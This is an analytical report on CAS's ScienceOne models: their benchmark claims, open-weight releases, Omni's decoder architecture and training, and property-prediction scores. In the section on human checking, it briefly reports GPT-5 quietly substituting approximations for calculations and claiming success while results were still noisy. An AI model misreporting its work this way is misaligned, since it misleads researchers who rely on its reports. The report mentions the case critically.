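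The two ScienceOne papers also describe the test differently. *S1-Omni* mentions only cone-beam scans, while *S1-Omni-Image* mentions both MRI and cone-beam scans. However, the scores of all the comparison models are identical in the two papers. The specialist's developers report in *Why Registration Quality Matters* (2025) that they entered both parts of the competition. The 34.78 figure could therefore cover a different mix of scans.

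The correct answers may differ too, depending on how the scans were aligned. The patient moves between the two scans, so they have to be aligned before they can be compared. *Why Registration Quality Matters* tested two alignment methods and obtained lower errors with one of them on its local test data. *When Misalignment Becomes Supervision* (2026) notes that scans in the 2023 competition were only shifted and rotated, whereas newer methods also bend one scan to fit the other. Omni's 47.87 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 0.4% of the full range, or one step on a scale of 256 greys, which is remarkably small for two scans made at different times.

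In describing the test, neither ScienceOne paper states which patients the team used, or whether the team ran the specialist model itself or copied a published score. Organisers of such competitions often keep the correct test images secret and score the entries on their own computers. If they did so here, the specialist model's score and Omni's come from different patients.

The two scores probably come from different protocols, so the 13 dB lead is not good evidence that Omni beats the specialist. The 5.84 dB lead over Qwen-Image is more credible because the ScienceOne team presumably measured both models the same way, but only Omni had trained on this kind of scan. The team could settle much of the question by running the specialist on the team's own slices and scoring the unedited cone-beam scans. If those scans also scored about 42 dB, Qwen-Image might have done little more than return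 its input.

PSNR is also an incomplete measure of medical value. *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy* (2026), the report on the competition, found only a moderate link between an image's similarity to the real CT and the accuracy of the resulting radiation dose. *S1-Omni* cautions that a high PSNR does not guarantee correct anatomy. The model card for *S1-Omni-Image* advises users to have experts review medical images and not to base diagnoses directly on them.

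## May and June 2026: what commentators said, and what had been released

The boldest claims about ScienceOne 100 appeared about three weeks after its launch, in Global Times' *China's New AI Model Highlights Unique Ecosystem Built on Tech Sharing* (2026). Global Times, whose English edition is written for readers abroad, belongs to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. According to the article, ScienceOne 100 is an "AI scientist" rather than a chatbot, it represents China's leading position in AI for science, and CAS has shared it with researchers around the world. The two people quoted on ScienceOne, Zeng Dajun and Zhang Jiajun, both work at the institute that leads the project.

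Two pieces from outside China discussed the country's use of AI in science. Digital Watch's *China advances AI-driven scientific research platform*, an unsigned note for readers interested in digital policy, repeated ScienceOne's launch figures without testing the system and called it a "decisive shift towards AI-led research infrastructure". Goodrich's article of 4 June, written for readers outside universities, assessed China's whole strategy for AI in science and did not mention ScienceOne.

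### Is ScienceOne 100 an "AI scientist"?

The Global Times article calls ScienceOne 100 an AI scientist, but Zhang, one of its developers, reserves that title for a later stage. He told the newspaper that the system should develop from a research tool into a collaborator, and ultimately into a virtual AI scientist that would, without help, collect and analyse data and form, test and refine a hypothesis. In his view, AI has already become a partner that can discuss research and suggest hypotheses, and systems like ScienceOne 100 have "laid the groundwork" for genuine AI scientists.

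The two discipline models with detailed papers do not meet Zhang's definition. A physicist decides which decay Dr. Sai measures, and Jinwu forecasts solar flares without forming hypotheses about the Sun. In May, Liu Beijiang of the Institute of High Energy Physics described the physics work to China Daily as automated workflows that reduce repetitive tasks and improve efficiency. In its launch report, Xinhua called ScienceOne 100 a model system "supporting scientific research".

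Some other Chinese projects come closer to the full cycle. At Peking University, an AI model proposes recipes and process conditions for solar cells, robots make the cells, and the results are fed back into the model. The team has made 50,000 cells this way on 11 linked robotic workstations, according to Xinhua's *As AI moves deeper into scientific research, experts weigh its promise, limits* (2026). The article also reports that GeneScientist, a crop-breeding system from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners, has identified and validated dozens of previously unreported gene functions in crops such as rice and maize.

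In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) rate AI systems by both the stage of research and the degree of autonomy, from assistants for single tasks to "machine scientists", because a system can be independent at one stage and depend on people at another. Even in the future they describe, people still frame the problems, judge the results and take responsibility for them. Goodrich reports that Zhou Dongzhan, who builds research agents at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, likewise sees the main value of human scientists in finding and defining new problems.

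People are also needed to check results. Brian Spears, a fusion scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, found GPT-5 useful but said it had quietly replaced detailed calculations with approximations that gave the expected trend, then reported success while the numbers were still obviously noisy. If an agent did this during a long job, its final report might still look convincing.

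Zhang also predicted that one scientist with ScienceOne 100 will be able to do work that now takes dozens or even hundreds of researchers. CAS's own launch figure, a 60% cut in research time, would mean a much smaller gain, with one person doing the work of two and a half.

The contrast with chatbots is partly fair. ScienceOne 100 includes models for spectra, cells and magnetic maps of the Sun, which an ordinary chatbot lacks, but researchers still instruct a language model in everyday sentences. The newspaper also said that the system is not a text-to-image generator, but the ScienceOne team released one a month later.

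### What outsiders could download

Most of the evidence for openness in the Global Times article concerns projects other than ScienceOne 100. The article cites DeepSeek's models, Huawei's contribution to the OpenHarmony operating system, and Hugging Face figures that put Chinese models at 41% of downloads over the past year. Zhu Yue, a legal scholar at Tongji University, praises Chinese developers for releasing weights, methods and datasets under permissive licences. The article provides no link, licence or access instructions for ScienceOne 100 itself.

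The ScienceOne team had nevertheless released a lot. By releasing S1-Base, it kept the promise that Yan had reported in May 2025. The table shows the main releases up to July 2026.

| Part of ScienceOne | Date | What outsiders could get |
|---|---|---|
| S1-Base | From September 2025 | Weights in three sizes, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| S1-Omni-Image | June 2026 | Weights, code for running the model, Apache 2.0 licence, 10,000 of about 314,000 training examples |
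| Omni | July 2026 | Weights, code, Apache 2.0 licence, 10,000 of more than 8 million training records |
| Eight discipline models of ScienceOne 100 | April 2026 | No download announced at the launch |

With the weights, a laboratory can run a model on its own computers, keep its data private and train the model further for its own field. The licence allows commercial use, although the *S1-Omni-Image* model card also requires users to follow the licences of the models and datasets the team built on. S1-Omni-Image has 54 billion parameters at two bytes each, so the weights alone need about 108 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has.

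These models are best described as open-weight. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* uses this term for models whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and use, even if the developer keeps the training data or methods private. The public samples contain about 3% of the training examples for S1-Omni-Image and about 0.1%, or one record in 800, for Omni. Outsiders can use the samples to study the data format and look for obvious errors. They cannot use them to retrain either model or to check whether the rest of the data included test questions, which matters for judging the benchmark scores.

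The discipline models seem to have remained available only to CAS and its partners. For example, only members of the Beijing Spectrometer collaboration can use Dr. Sai. So outsiders could download the language and image models, but not the system behind the particle physics and solar flare results that open the Global Times article.

Zhang said that CAS was working closely with countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign investment and cooperation, and was using ScienceOne 100 to support their research. One visible result is the ANSO Science Lecture Series, a set of online lectures for an alliance of science organisations from these countries. In a session posted on 22 May, Liu Qiang explained how to clean, align and label scientific data for AI, and how ScienceOne combines language models with models for particular kinds of data. Such lectures could help a foreign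 laboratory prepare its own data, but they do not give it access to the discipline models.

According to Zhao, more than 50 CAS institutes and over 30 other universities, research bodies and state-owned companies were using ScienceOne by July, and it was also reaching other countries through ANSO and UNESCO. Judging by these numbers, most organised use was probably still within China.

### Misuse in biology and chemistry

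A model that helps chemists avoid toxic molecules could also help someone look for them. Developers can test for this by asking a model how to do dangerous things, such as make a poison or make a pathogen more harmful, and measuring how often it complies and how useful its answers are. These tests are especially important for open-weight models because developers cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded, and users can train a model to stop refusing.

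The *S1-Omni-Image* card reports no such test. The limitations it lists concern faulty images and honest users who trust a wrong answer, but do not cover people who want to cause harm. The team's published scores for S1-Base and S1-VL measure ability in subjects such as chemistry, biology and medicine, not safety.

The missing test matters more for Omni, which estimates toxicity and other chemical properties, than for a program that draws diagrams and edits scans. Chinese researchers do test language models for dangerous scientific knowledge. Dongbi Tech Data and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics put 313 high-risk science and technology questions to language models, according to Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, a press release from August 2026. The ScienceOne team could use similar questions before its next release.

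### Is China ahead in AI for science?

The best evidence for a Chinese lead predates ScienceOne. The European Commission's working paper *Artificial intelligence in science* (2025) examined the use of AI in 80 scientific fields from 2000 to 2022 and concludes that China has overtaken the United States and the European Union in research that uses AI, leading in novelty and impact as well as in the number of papers. Macao News' *China is significantly outpacing the US and EU* (2025) adds that the overall effect of AI on novelty and impact was strongest in China. Goodrich cites the Commission's study as a sign that China's early efforts are paying off.

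The study supports a claim about Chinese research as a whole up to 2022. ScienceOne came out in 2025, so it could not have contributed to that lead. The study counts and rates papers, so it cannot show whether Chinese scientific models are better than foreign ones. *Artificial intelligence in science* notes that the effect of AI varied considerably from field to field, which means a national average reveals little about any one discipline.

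Figures on research into AI itself, such as new training methods, also come up often in this debate. In 2024, China published as much AI research as the United States, Britain and the European Union combined, and received more than 40% of the world's citation attention, according to Research Information's *China outpacing rest of the world in AI research*. But a country could lead in this research and still make little use of AI in chemistry or astronomy.

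Global Times does not compare ScienceOne 100 with any foreign system by name. It relies on Zeng's description of it as one of the first complete systems of its kind, with a foundation model, discipline models and applications. That may be true of the combination, but competing Chinese groups had already released comparable parts, so any lead China has comes from several groups. A Shanghai institute released Baiyulan, a family of scientific models with versions for chemical synthesis and fluids, in 2023. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government, the Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro in February 2026 and calls it the largest open scientific model in the world. The model uses eight of its 512 sub-networks, or about 22 billion parameters, at a time.

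General models may matter as much as scientific ones. Goodrich argues that models such as DeepSeek's could be enough to advance China's strategy. In preliminary tests on tasks from real papers, Sun Huan, a researcher at Ohio State University, found that DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1 and that o1 cost 13 times as much to run, though both models are now old. Goodrich also expected versions of DeepSeek trained for science to appear soon, but the largest S1-Base model was already such a version.

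American companies have similar ambitions. Google presented its Gemini for Science tools shortly before Goodrich's article appeared, and Google's Pushmeet Kohli wrote that AI was moving from helping with science to beginning to do it. None of the May and June commentary includes a fair test of who leads, which would give Chinese and American systems the same new research problems, with the same tools and amount of computing.

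### The Genesis Mission

The closest American counterpart to China's policy is the Trump administration's Genesis Mission. It involves several government departments, and its launch video promises to unite the country's best minds, most powerful computers and scientific data in "one living system for discovery". Zeng describes ScienceOne in similar terms, as a move from scattered, closed projects to shared platforms. But ScienceOne is a single academy's project, so the Genesis Mission is easier to compare with the "AI Plus" guideline and the five-year plan.

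Goodrich compares the two countries' strategies, not their results. He sees two advantages unique to China: political and financial support from the state, and the influence of E Weinan, who gave the field its name. He warns that China could gain a strategic advantage if the American effort loses momentum. State support is not unique to China now that the Genesis Mission exists, although China's national programme began more than two and a half years earlier.

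The Chinese government's role could also help if AI disrupts scientific careers. Goodrich expects officials to monitor how well AI serves national research goals and to intervene if it severely affects jobs. He says the arrangement will succeed only if the country's leaders listen to working researchers.

### More papers on fewer topics

Even a clear lead in AI for science might not mean better science. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million research papers. The team included researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the University of Chicago. According to *Study says AI narrows research focus* (Zou, 2026), Li Yong of Tsinghua, who led the work, wanted to explain why famous AI breakthroughs had coincided with a decline in disruptive discoveries.

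With so many papers, the team could not read each one to see whether its authors had used AI. It trained a language model to recognise such papers and compared the model's answers with labels from experts. The model had an F1 score of 0.875, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were both 0.875, one in eight papers that the model labelled as using AI would not have used it, and the model would miss one in eight papers that did. Errors of this size make individual labels unreliable but matter less for averages over millions of papers, unless error rates differ between fields.

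The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* summarises the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Papers published by scientists who use AI | 3.02 times as many as by those who do not |
| Citations received | 4.85 times as many |
| Time to become a research leader | 1.4 years shorter |
| Range of topics studied across science | 4.63% smaller |
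| Engagement between scientists | 22% lower |

The first two figures imply roughly 1.6 times as many citations per paper. AI may not have caused the difference, because scientists with more money, larger teams or more ambition may also be more likely to use it. The narrowing is small by comparison, but it concerns science as a whole. A scientist may do well by joining a crowded, data-rich field, while questions with little data get less attention.

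This finding is compatible with the European Commission's more favourable one. The Commission's study examined novelty and impact, while Hao and colleagues examined how widely research spreads across topics. Many papers could each contain something new and still be concentrated in the same few areas.

AI can also draw attention to neglected subjects. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after AlphaFold predicted previously unknown protein structures, basic research on those proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins whose structures were already known. Laboratories continued to determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate, apparently using the predictions as an aid. But Hill and Stein found no sign yet that early drug development had turned to the less-studied proteins.

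A tool may narrow or widen research depending on what it supplies. AlphaFold provided information where none existed, which made unfamiliar proteins easier to study. A program that searches existing papers for promising directions has more to work with in popular fields. ScienceOne includes both kinds of tool. Its first version incorporated AlphaFold, and ScienceOne 100 can recommend research directions. If dozens of institutes followed the same recommendations, they could end up working on the same problems.

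Neither study measured ScienceOne's effect. Hao and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in December 2024, before the platform existed. CAS could investigate this by comparing the topics its institutes study before and after they adopt ScienceOne, with similar institutes that do not use it as a control group.

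## July 2026: how ScienceOne Omni works

Omni combines S1-VL with a set of decoders for results that are hard to express in words, such as atomic positions. S1-VL reads the request, writes an explanation and chooses a decoder, which then produces the number, molecule, protein or image. *S1-Omni* describes the design in equations and includes complete requests with the model's responses.

### From a molecule to a number

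One of these requests concerns pentane, a liquid whose molecule is a chain of five carbon atoms. Its SMILES string is `CCCCC`. The user asks for its solubility in water as log S, the base-10 logarithm of the number of moles that dissolve in a litre. Omni handles the request as follows:

1. The program combines the question and the SMILES string into one text and splits it into tokens.
2. S1-VL computes a hidden state for every token. Engineers call this step prefill, and it ends before the model has written a word.
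3. S1-VL writes about 400 words of explanation. It identifies pentane, notes that the molecule cannot form hydrogen bonds with water and concludes that it will dissolve poorly, but gives no number.
4. S1-VL ends its response with a task token, a marker that the user does not see. In this case the marker calls for a numerical property.
5. The program averages the hidden states from step 2.
6. The decoder for properties calculates its weighted sum from this average and returns −3.2656.

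This log S corresponds to about 39 milligrams per litre, and reference works give about 40. But pentane is so common that a good estimate for it is little evidence of how the model handles new molecules.

In plain notation, the paper's equations for these steps are:

H = Read(c)

(s, r, a) = Write(H)

e = Extractₛ(H)

ŷ = Gₛ(e, x)

output = (r, a) without a task token, or (r, a, ŷ) with one

The symbols have these meanings:

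- c is the full request, which combines the user's words with the scientific object.
- H is the set of hidden states that S1-VL computes while it reads c.
- s is the task token, r is the written reasoning (which can be empty) and a is the written answer.
- Extractₛ is the rule that turns H into e, the input for the decoder. For pentane, the rule is to take the average.
- x is the scientific object in its original form, such as a protein sequence or an image. Some decoders read it directly, but the one for properties does not.
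- Gₛ is the decoder, and ŷ is its result.

The small s shows that the task token selects both the rule and the decoder. If a user asks why pentane floats on water, the model needs no decoder, so it outputs only text.

Word order in a request may also affect the result, because each hidden state reflects only the text up to that point. The pentane request mentions solubility before the molecule, so the states for the carbon atoms can reflect what the user wants to know. If the molecule came first, only the states for later words could reflect both the molecule and the question.

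### Explanations that do not match the results

The written reasoning r does not appear in the equations for e and ŷ. It can influence the result only by affecting which task token S1-VL writes at the end. Omni's explanation of a property is therefore separate from the calculation that produces the number.

The written answer and the decoder's output can differ widely, as the paper's examples show. In one, a user enters a protein sequence and asks which amino acids touch DNA. The written answer ends with a list of 15 amino acids and their positions, but only four of them match the amino acid at that position in the sequence. The decoder returns 12 positions. Only three positions appear in both lists, and the written answer names the wrong amino acid at all three.

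In another example, the team asked where a protein binds to other proteins, once with the question on its own and once after an unrelated conversation. The decoder returned the same 26 positions both times, but the two explanations listed different amino acids. One explanation placed the protein in the interleukin-1 family, a group of immune signalling proteins, but the sequence is that of ribonuclease A, a well-known cow enzyme that cuts up RNA.

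Omni's explanations of small molecules can also be wrong. Its description of the antihistamine astemizole included a piperazine ring and a quinazoline, but the molecule contains a piperidine ring and a benzimidazole.

iFeng Tech reported from the launch week that Omni's use of scientific laws and expert experience makes its reasoning easier to interpret and verify. A chemist can check the explanation, but finding it correct would not confirm the number, and finding it wrong would not refute it.

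### Protein sites, spectra, protein structures and images

The table shows how Omni handles each kind of result. The first row also covers yes-or-no properties, such as whether a drug blocks a certain enzyme.

| Result | Hidden states used | Additional input | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number or class | Average over the request | None | Weighted sum, shared by all properties |
| Sites on a protein | One per token | Features of each amino acid from ESM2 | Classifier for each amino acid |
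| Molecule from a spectrum | States converted for the decoder | Features of the spectrum from SpecFormer | Diffusion model for molecules |
| Protein structure | One state for the whole request | Protein sequence | SimpleFold-700M |
| Image | One per token | Original image, when editing | Qwen-Image generator |

Averaging works badly for protein sites because it discards information about individual amino acids. The team tested four designs on finding the parts of an antibody that touch its target. When the language model wrote out the positions as text, its F1 score was close to 0, and a classifier that read only the last hidden state did no better. Keeping a separate hidden state for each amino acid raised the score to about 0.30.

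The final design scored 0.536. It represents each amino acid with features from ESM2, a protein model from Meta, and compares these features with the hidden states of the request. For each amino acid, the decoder then averages the hidden states, giving the most relevant ones more weight. This method, called cross-attention, lets one decoder look for seven kinds of site, because the request specifies whether to look for sites that bind DNA, metals or something else. The last step added both ESM2 and cross-attention, so the test cannot show how much each contributed.

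Omni receives a spectrum in two forms, as a picture for S1-VL and as measured values for SpecFormer. The molecular decoder uses both to guide the gradual transformation of random noise into a molecule.

To find out what information S1-VL extracts from the picture, the team trained a small classifier to recognise 20 chemical groups from the hidden states for infrared spectra. With a plain average of the states, the classifier got all 20 right for 48.33% of 2,048 test molecules. With learned weights, which let some parts of the picture count more than others, the figure was 72.92%. Evidence for a chemical group often lies in one narrow peak, which a plain average mixes with long, uninformative stretches of the spectrum.

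For protein structures, Omni uses SimpleFold-700M, an open model from Apple that can already predict a structure from a sequence. The team left it unchanged and trained only a small network that passes it a hidden state from S1-VL. This barely raised the average score, from 0.8288 to 0.8298 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match of the overall shape. Training SimpleFold as well lowered the score to 0.8279.

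Unlike the other decoders, the image generator appears to use the written reasoning. In *S1-Omni-Image*, it receives the hidden states of the request, the plan and the reply. *S1-Omni* says that all its decoders receive the hidden states from before the answer, but it also says that the written plan guides the image generator. A plan for positions and labels would be of no use to a generator that received only those earlier states, so the plan probably does reach it.

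### The eight million training records

The team worked with research institutions and subject experts to build a collection of more than 8 million records for over 200 research tasks. The collection covers chemistry, biology, materials, physics and medical imaging, along with general text and images. Each record contains a request, the correct outputs, the type of task and notes such as the source and units.

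The text part of the correct output contains the reasoning, the answer and the task token. The other part is the scientific result, such as a measured solubility or the positions of atoms. The team keeps the result out of the text so S1-VL cannot learn to copy it from there.

The collection includes general tasks as well as scientific ones, and the team left the reasoning blank wherever the evidence could not support a reliable explanation. Press reports therefore overstate slightly when they describe it as 8 million items of scientific reasoning.

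The team prepares the records by writing explanations that follow scientific rules and then checking them, a method it calls "natural-world knowledge alignment". The work has three phases.

Before adding reworded versions or explanations, the team removes duplicates and any records that overlap with the test questions, then divides the rest into training, validation and test sets. It does this first because a reworded test question would be harder to detect. These precautions don't cover the material that Alibaba used to train Qwen, which may have included some of the same public data.

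In the second phase, scientific laws and experts determine which evidence an explanation should cover. For a crystal, this includes its composition, its symmetry and the surroundings of each atom. For a spectrum, it includes which peaks are present and which are missing. For a drug, the explanation has to fit the exact property in question, because a molecule that an enzyme breaks down does not necessarily block that enzyme.

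In the third phase, the team checks whether the evidence, the explanation, the answer and the known result agree. For example, it rejects explanations that give an atom in a molecule an impossible number of bonds, and structures proposed for a spectrum that don't account for its main peaks. It also checks units, the numbering of amino acids and whether the result has leaked into the text. Finally, it balances the number of records per task and adds versions in other languages.

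iFeng Tech reported that the team had turned scientists' ways of thinking into rules for the model's reasoning. That is a fair description of the instructions, but scientists did not write millions of explanations by hand. In the experiment that compares kinds of reasoning, all the explanations came from Qwen3.7, another Alibaba model. Experts can define what Qwen should consider, but the explanations may still contain Qwen's mistakes.

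### The two training stages

In the first stage, the team trained S1-VL, which had already gone through four stages of its own, to write the reasoning, answer and task token in each record. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p

Here N is the number of tokens in the correct responses, and p is the probability the model gives each correct token, given the request and the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a correct token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.30.

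This stage does not use the scientific results. It trains S1-VL to explain why pentane dissolves poorly, without giving it the measured solubility. The team's idea is that learning to explain solubility will make the hidden states contain information that a simple decoder can use to estimate it.

In the second stage, the team froze S1-VL and trained the decoders separately. For each decoder, the loss is

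L = average of loss(G(e, x), y)

where y is the correct result and G(e, x) is the decoder's result. The measure of error depends on the task. For numbers, it is the distance from the correct value. For molecules, protein structures and images, it depends on how the decoder generates its output.

For protein sites, the measure is

loss = −[k × y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if an amino acid belongs to the binding site and 0 if it does not, and p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that y is 1. The factor k increases the penalty for missing a site, because binding sites, like strong solar flares, are so rare that a decoder could otherwise be right most of the time by never predicting one. The paper does not give the value of k.

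Because S1-VL is frozen, the team can add or replace a decoder without affecting the others. But a decoder cannot correct S1-VL, so if the hidden states lack a detail that determines a property, the second stage cannot add it.

### Which choices mattered

The team tested its design in ablations, experiments that change only one part of a model. The clearest result came from varying the quality of the reasoning in the first stage. On six properties of materials, the mean absolute error (MAE) was 17.3 with structured reasoning, 20.5 with none and 34.8 with free-form reasoning.

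Qwen3.7 wrote both the structured and the free-form reasoning, and only the instructions differed. For the structured reasoning, it had to describe the crystal's composition and geometry, pick the three to five factors most relevant to the property and state whether each would raise or lower it. For the free-form reasoning, it could analyse the crystal in any way. The paper suggests that free-form explanations vary so much in content and order that S1-VL learns little of use from them.

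The six errors come from properties with different units, so properties with large values dominate the average error. The paper also reports the mean absolute deviation (MAD), roughly the error from always guessing the average value, divided by the model's MAE. A ratio below 1 means the model did worse than that guess. Structured reasoning scored 1.260, no reasoning 0.941 and free-form reasoning 0.888, so only structured reasoning beat the guess overall.

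Structured reasoning is not necessarily more accurate, however, and *S1-Omni* cautions that a template does not guarantee correct facts. The paper prints both kinds of explanation for the "spillage" of a crystal of lutetium, zinc and palladium. In the database used for the test, spillage measures how much the interaction between electrons' spin and motion changes their wave functions. The free-form explanation defines this correctly, but the structured one confuses it with a measure of how well a simplified mathematical description fits the electrons.

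The next table shows experiments on six chemical and six material properties. In the first five rows, one decoder serves all the properties.

| Setting | Training records | Chemical classes (F1, higher is better) | Chemical values (RMSE, lower is better) | Material values (MAD/MAE, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States from request, reasoning and answer | 27,000 | 0.773 | 1.663 | 0.899 |
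| States from request only | 27,000 | 0.822 | 0.908 | 1.454 |
| States from request only | 140,000 | 0.874 | 0.879 | 1.555 |
| Same, with S1-VL trained too | 27,000 | 0.862 | 0.855 | 1.525 |
| Same, with S1-VL trained too | 140,000 | 0.872 | 0.790 | 1.865 |
| Frozen S1-VL, separate decoder for each property | 140,000 | 0.871 | 0.825 | 2.028 |

Reading the hidden states before the answer helped with classes and materials as well as chemical values. In the pentane example, the question has about a dozen words and the response about 400, so an average over both would mostly reflect the response. For protein structures, the decoder receives a single state instead of an average, and it made almost no difference whether that state came from before or after the answer.

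Separate decoders improved numerical predictions, especially for materials, but not classification. A shared decoder has to use the same weighted sum for properties on different scales, such as a dielectric constant of 30.15 and a spillage of 0.215, both from the paper's examples. Separate decoders give each property weights that suit its scale.

Another solution is to put all the properties on a common scale before training. With this change, Omni beat a specialist model or came within 5% of it on 18 of 48 properties, up from 15, although outright wins fell from eight to seven. The team decided against it for the released model because the program would have to identify the exact property in every request to convert the result back, and in open-ended use it might misidentify it.

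Training S1-VL together with the decoder also improved the numerical estimates. The released model does not use joint training, presumably because changing S1-VL to predict properties better could disrupt the other decoders. The paper reports no experiment that combines joint training with separate decoders, so the table may not include the best setting for predicting properties.

The team tried to narrow the search by having the model state a likely range before the final number. This had almost no effect on the error, which was 0.2812 with the range and 0.2814 without it.

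### Did the team rebuild the architecture?

At the launch event covered by iFeng Tech, Xu Nan said that the team had rebuilt the underlying architecture for Panshi 2.0 and trained general reasoning and specialised scientific abilities together in a single model.

In Omni, one model processes every request and supplies hidden states to all the decoders. This is a substantial change from the 2025 version of ScienceOne, which passed requests to separate models. Omni's first training stage mixes general and scientific tasks, which fits the description of joint training.

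ScienceOne Omni's underlying language model still has the Qwen architecture used in *S1-VL*, and Omni adds decoders to it. The team froze S1-VL and then trained the decoders separately, so the second stage was not joint training. Information flows almost entirely one way, from S1-VL to the decoders, and the paper lists a deeper exchange between them as a future goal.

The paper's section on limitations is much more modest than the launch. It describes Omni as an initial step and acknowledges four main shortcomings.

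The first is that Omni has had no large-scale scientific pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The Shanghai AI Laboratory continued pretraining on a large scale for Intern-S1, but the Omni team only trained an existing model on selected tasks. It therefore does not know how much Omni would improve with more data, parameters or computing power.

Omni also depends on outside decoders for its most complex results, because S1-VL cannot generate molecular structures, protein coordinates or images by itself. The protein structure decoder comes from Apple and the image decoder from Alibaba. The one for molecules is apparently based on DiffSpectra, the earlier model that SpecFormer belongs to. Using these decoders is sensible because they already handle geometry and images well. But it makes Omni less of a single model than the launch suggested, and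 its results have to be compared with what each decoder could do alone.

Scientific training made the model worse at some general tasks, but the paper does not specify which ones or by how much. A laboratory that wants one model for both chemistry and everyday writing would need to run its own tests.

Finally, most of the tests consist of one request and one response. The paper includes little about long projects in which a model must plan, use tools and correct its mistakes. Its only test of a longer conversation is the one that ended with the ribonuclease A request, after the model had introduced itself and written a lesson plan on simultaneous equations. The introduction listed analysing waveforms and operating scientific tools as abilities, but the paper reports no test of either.

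The paper also shows individual failures. In one, Omni appears to give two values for the log S of the same molecule, −2.5156 before the explanation and −3.672 after it, which is a difference of about 14 times in solubility. The paper presents this as a sign of an unstable prediction. However, it prints the second value as −3.6719999999999997, which looks more like a stored reference value than decoder output, in which case the example shows an ordinary prediction error rather than instability.

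### The computing hardware

Liu Zhen and Fan Xianglong (2026) write in *磐石·科学基础大模型2.0持续探索科学智能新范式* that CAS combined three kinds of computing for Omni: supercomputing (超算), AI computing (智算) and "fast computing" (速算). The last term probably refers to computers built for scientific simulation, such as the Tianqiong (天穹) from the Chinese company 思朗科技.

These machines run two main kinds of simulation. Molecular dynamics calculates the forces on each atom, moves the atoms a tiny step and repeats this many times. Quantum chemistry calculates how electrons behave in a molecule, which determines properties such as its energy and spectrum. Xinhua reports that the results help train and test the model. Simulations can supply data where laboratory measurements are scarce, but a model trained on them also learns their approximations. Neither article says how many of the 8 million records came from simulations.

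The launch reports and *S1-Omni* also don't give the number and type of processors that trained Omni, the training time or the cost. The team had used Nvidia processors to train S1-VL, so Omni's core did not come from Chinese hardware alone. Computing power seems to have been limited, since *S1-Omni* says the team used the version of SimpleFold with 700 million parameters and planned to try larger ones "when computational resources permit".

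## July 2026: Omni's scores on molecules and materials

The largest group of the ScienceOne team's tests of Omni covered properties of molecules and materials. The team compared Omni's estimates of 48 properties with those of specialist models and two general models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. *S1-Omni* reports that Omni beat the stronger general model on 40 of the 48, but the best specialist on only 8.

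| Group of tests | Properties | What the models estimate | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoleculeNet | 7 | Solubility, toxicity, side effects and other traits of molecules | ChemFM-3B |
| ADMET | 18 | How the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug, and whether the drug is toxic | ChemFM-3B |
| COMPAS-1D | 4 | Electronic properties of molecules made of fused carbon rings | ChemFM-3B |
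| QM9 | 7 | Electronic and thermal properties of small molecules | Uni-Mol2 |
| JARVIS-DFT | 10 | Electronic, optical and mechanical properties of crystals | LLM-Prop, MatBERT |
| Materials Project | 2 | Whether a crystal is stable, and what type of band gap it has | LLM-Prop, MatBERT |

The correct answers in the last four groups come from quantum-mechanical calculations. A model that matches them could save computing time, but its estimates may still differ from laboratory measurements.

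### How to read the scores

Most of the yes-or-no tests use ROC-AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If a model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two drugs that enter the brain, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that don't, it ranks three of the four positive-negative pairs correctly, so its ROC-AUC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

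Five drug tests instead use PRC-AUC, which averages the model's precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing gets a PRC-AUC roughly equal to the share of positive cases, so 0.5 is good if one compound in ten is positive but poor if half are.

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of a model's errors on a numerical property. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large errors more weight. If a model is exactly right on three molecules and off by 4 on a fourth, its MAE is 1 and its RMSE is 2. Four drug tests use Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the molecules. It is 1 for the correct order, about 0 for a random one and −1 for the reverse.

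The ten numerical tests on crystals use MAD/MAE, the ratio from the team's experiments on reasoning, where 1 is no better than guessing the mean:

MAD/MAE = average distance of the true values from their mean / average error of the model

If three crystals have band gaps of 1, 3 and 5 electronvolts (eV), always guessing the mean of 3 eV gives an average error of 1.33 eV. A model with an average error of 0.67 eV would score 2, and one with an average error of 2 eV would score 0.67. According to *Atomistic Language Models Understand and Generate Materials* (2026), a model must score at least 5 to count as good on LLM4Mat-Bench, a benchmark.

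### The eight wins over specialists

All eight wins are on molecules, and seven of them concern drugs. The specialist in each case is ChemFM-3B.

| Property | Measure | ChemFM-3B | Better general model | Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the blood-brain barrier | ROC-AUC | 0.751 | 0.679 | 0.858 |
| Blocks hERG, a channel in heart muscle | ROC-AUC | 0.848 | 0.562 | 0.873 |
| Passes from the gut into the blood | ROC-AUC | 0.984 | 0.596 | 0.992 |
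| The enzyme CYP3A4 breaks it down | ROC-AUC | 0.654 | 0.536 | 0.665 |
| The enzyme CYP2C9 breaks it down | PRC-AUC | 0.414 | 0.543 | 0.697 |
| Blocks CYP2C9 | PRC-AUC | 0.788 | 0.575 | 0.829 |
| Blocks CYP2D6 | PRC-AUC | 0.704 | 0.650 | 0.882 |
| Energy released or absorbed on entering water (FreeSolv) | RMSE, lower is better | 0.830 | 29.29 | 0.709 |

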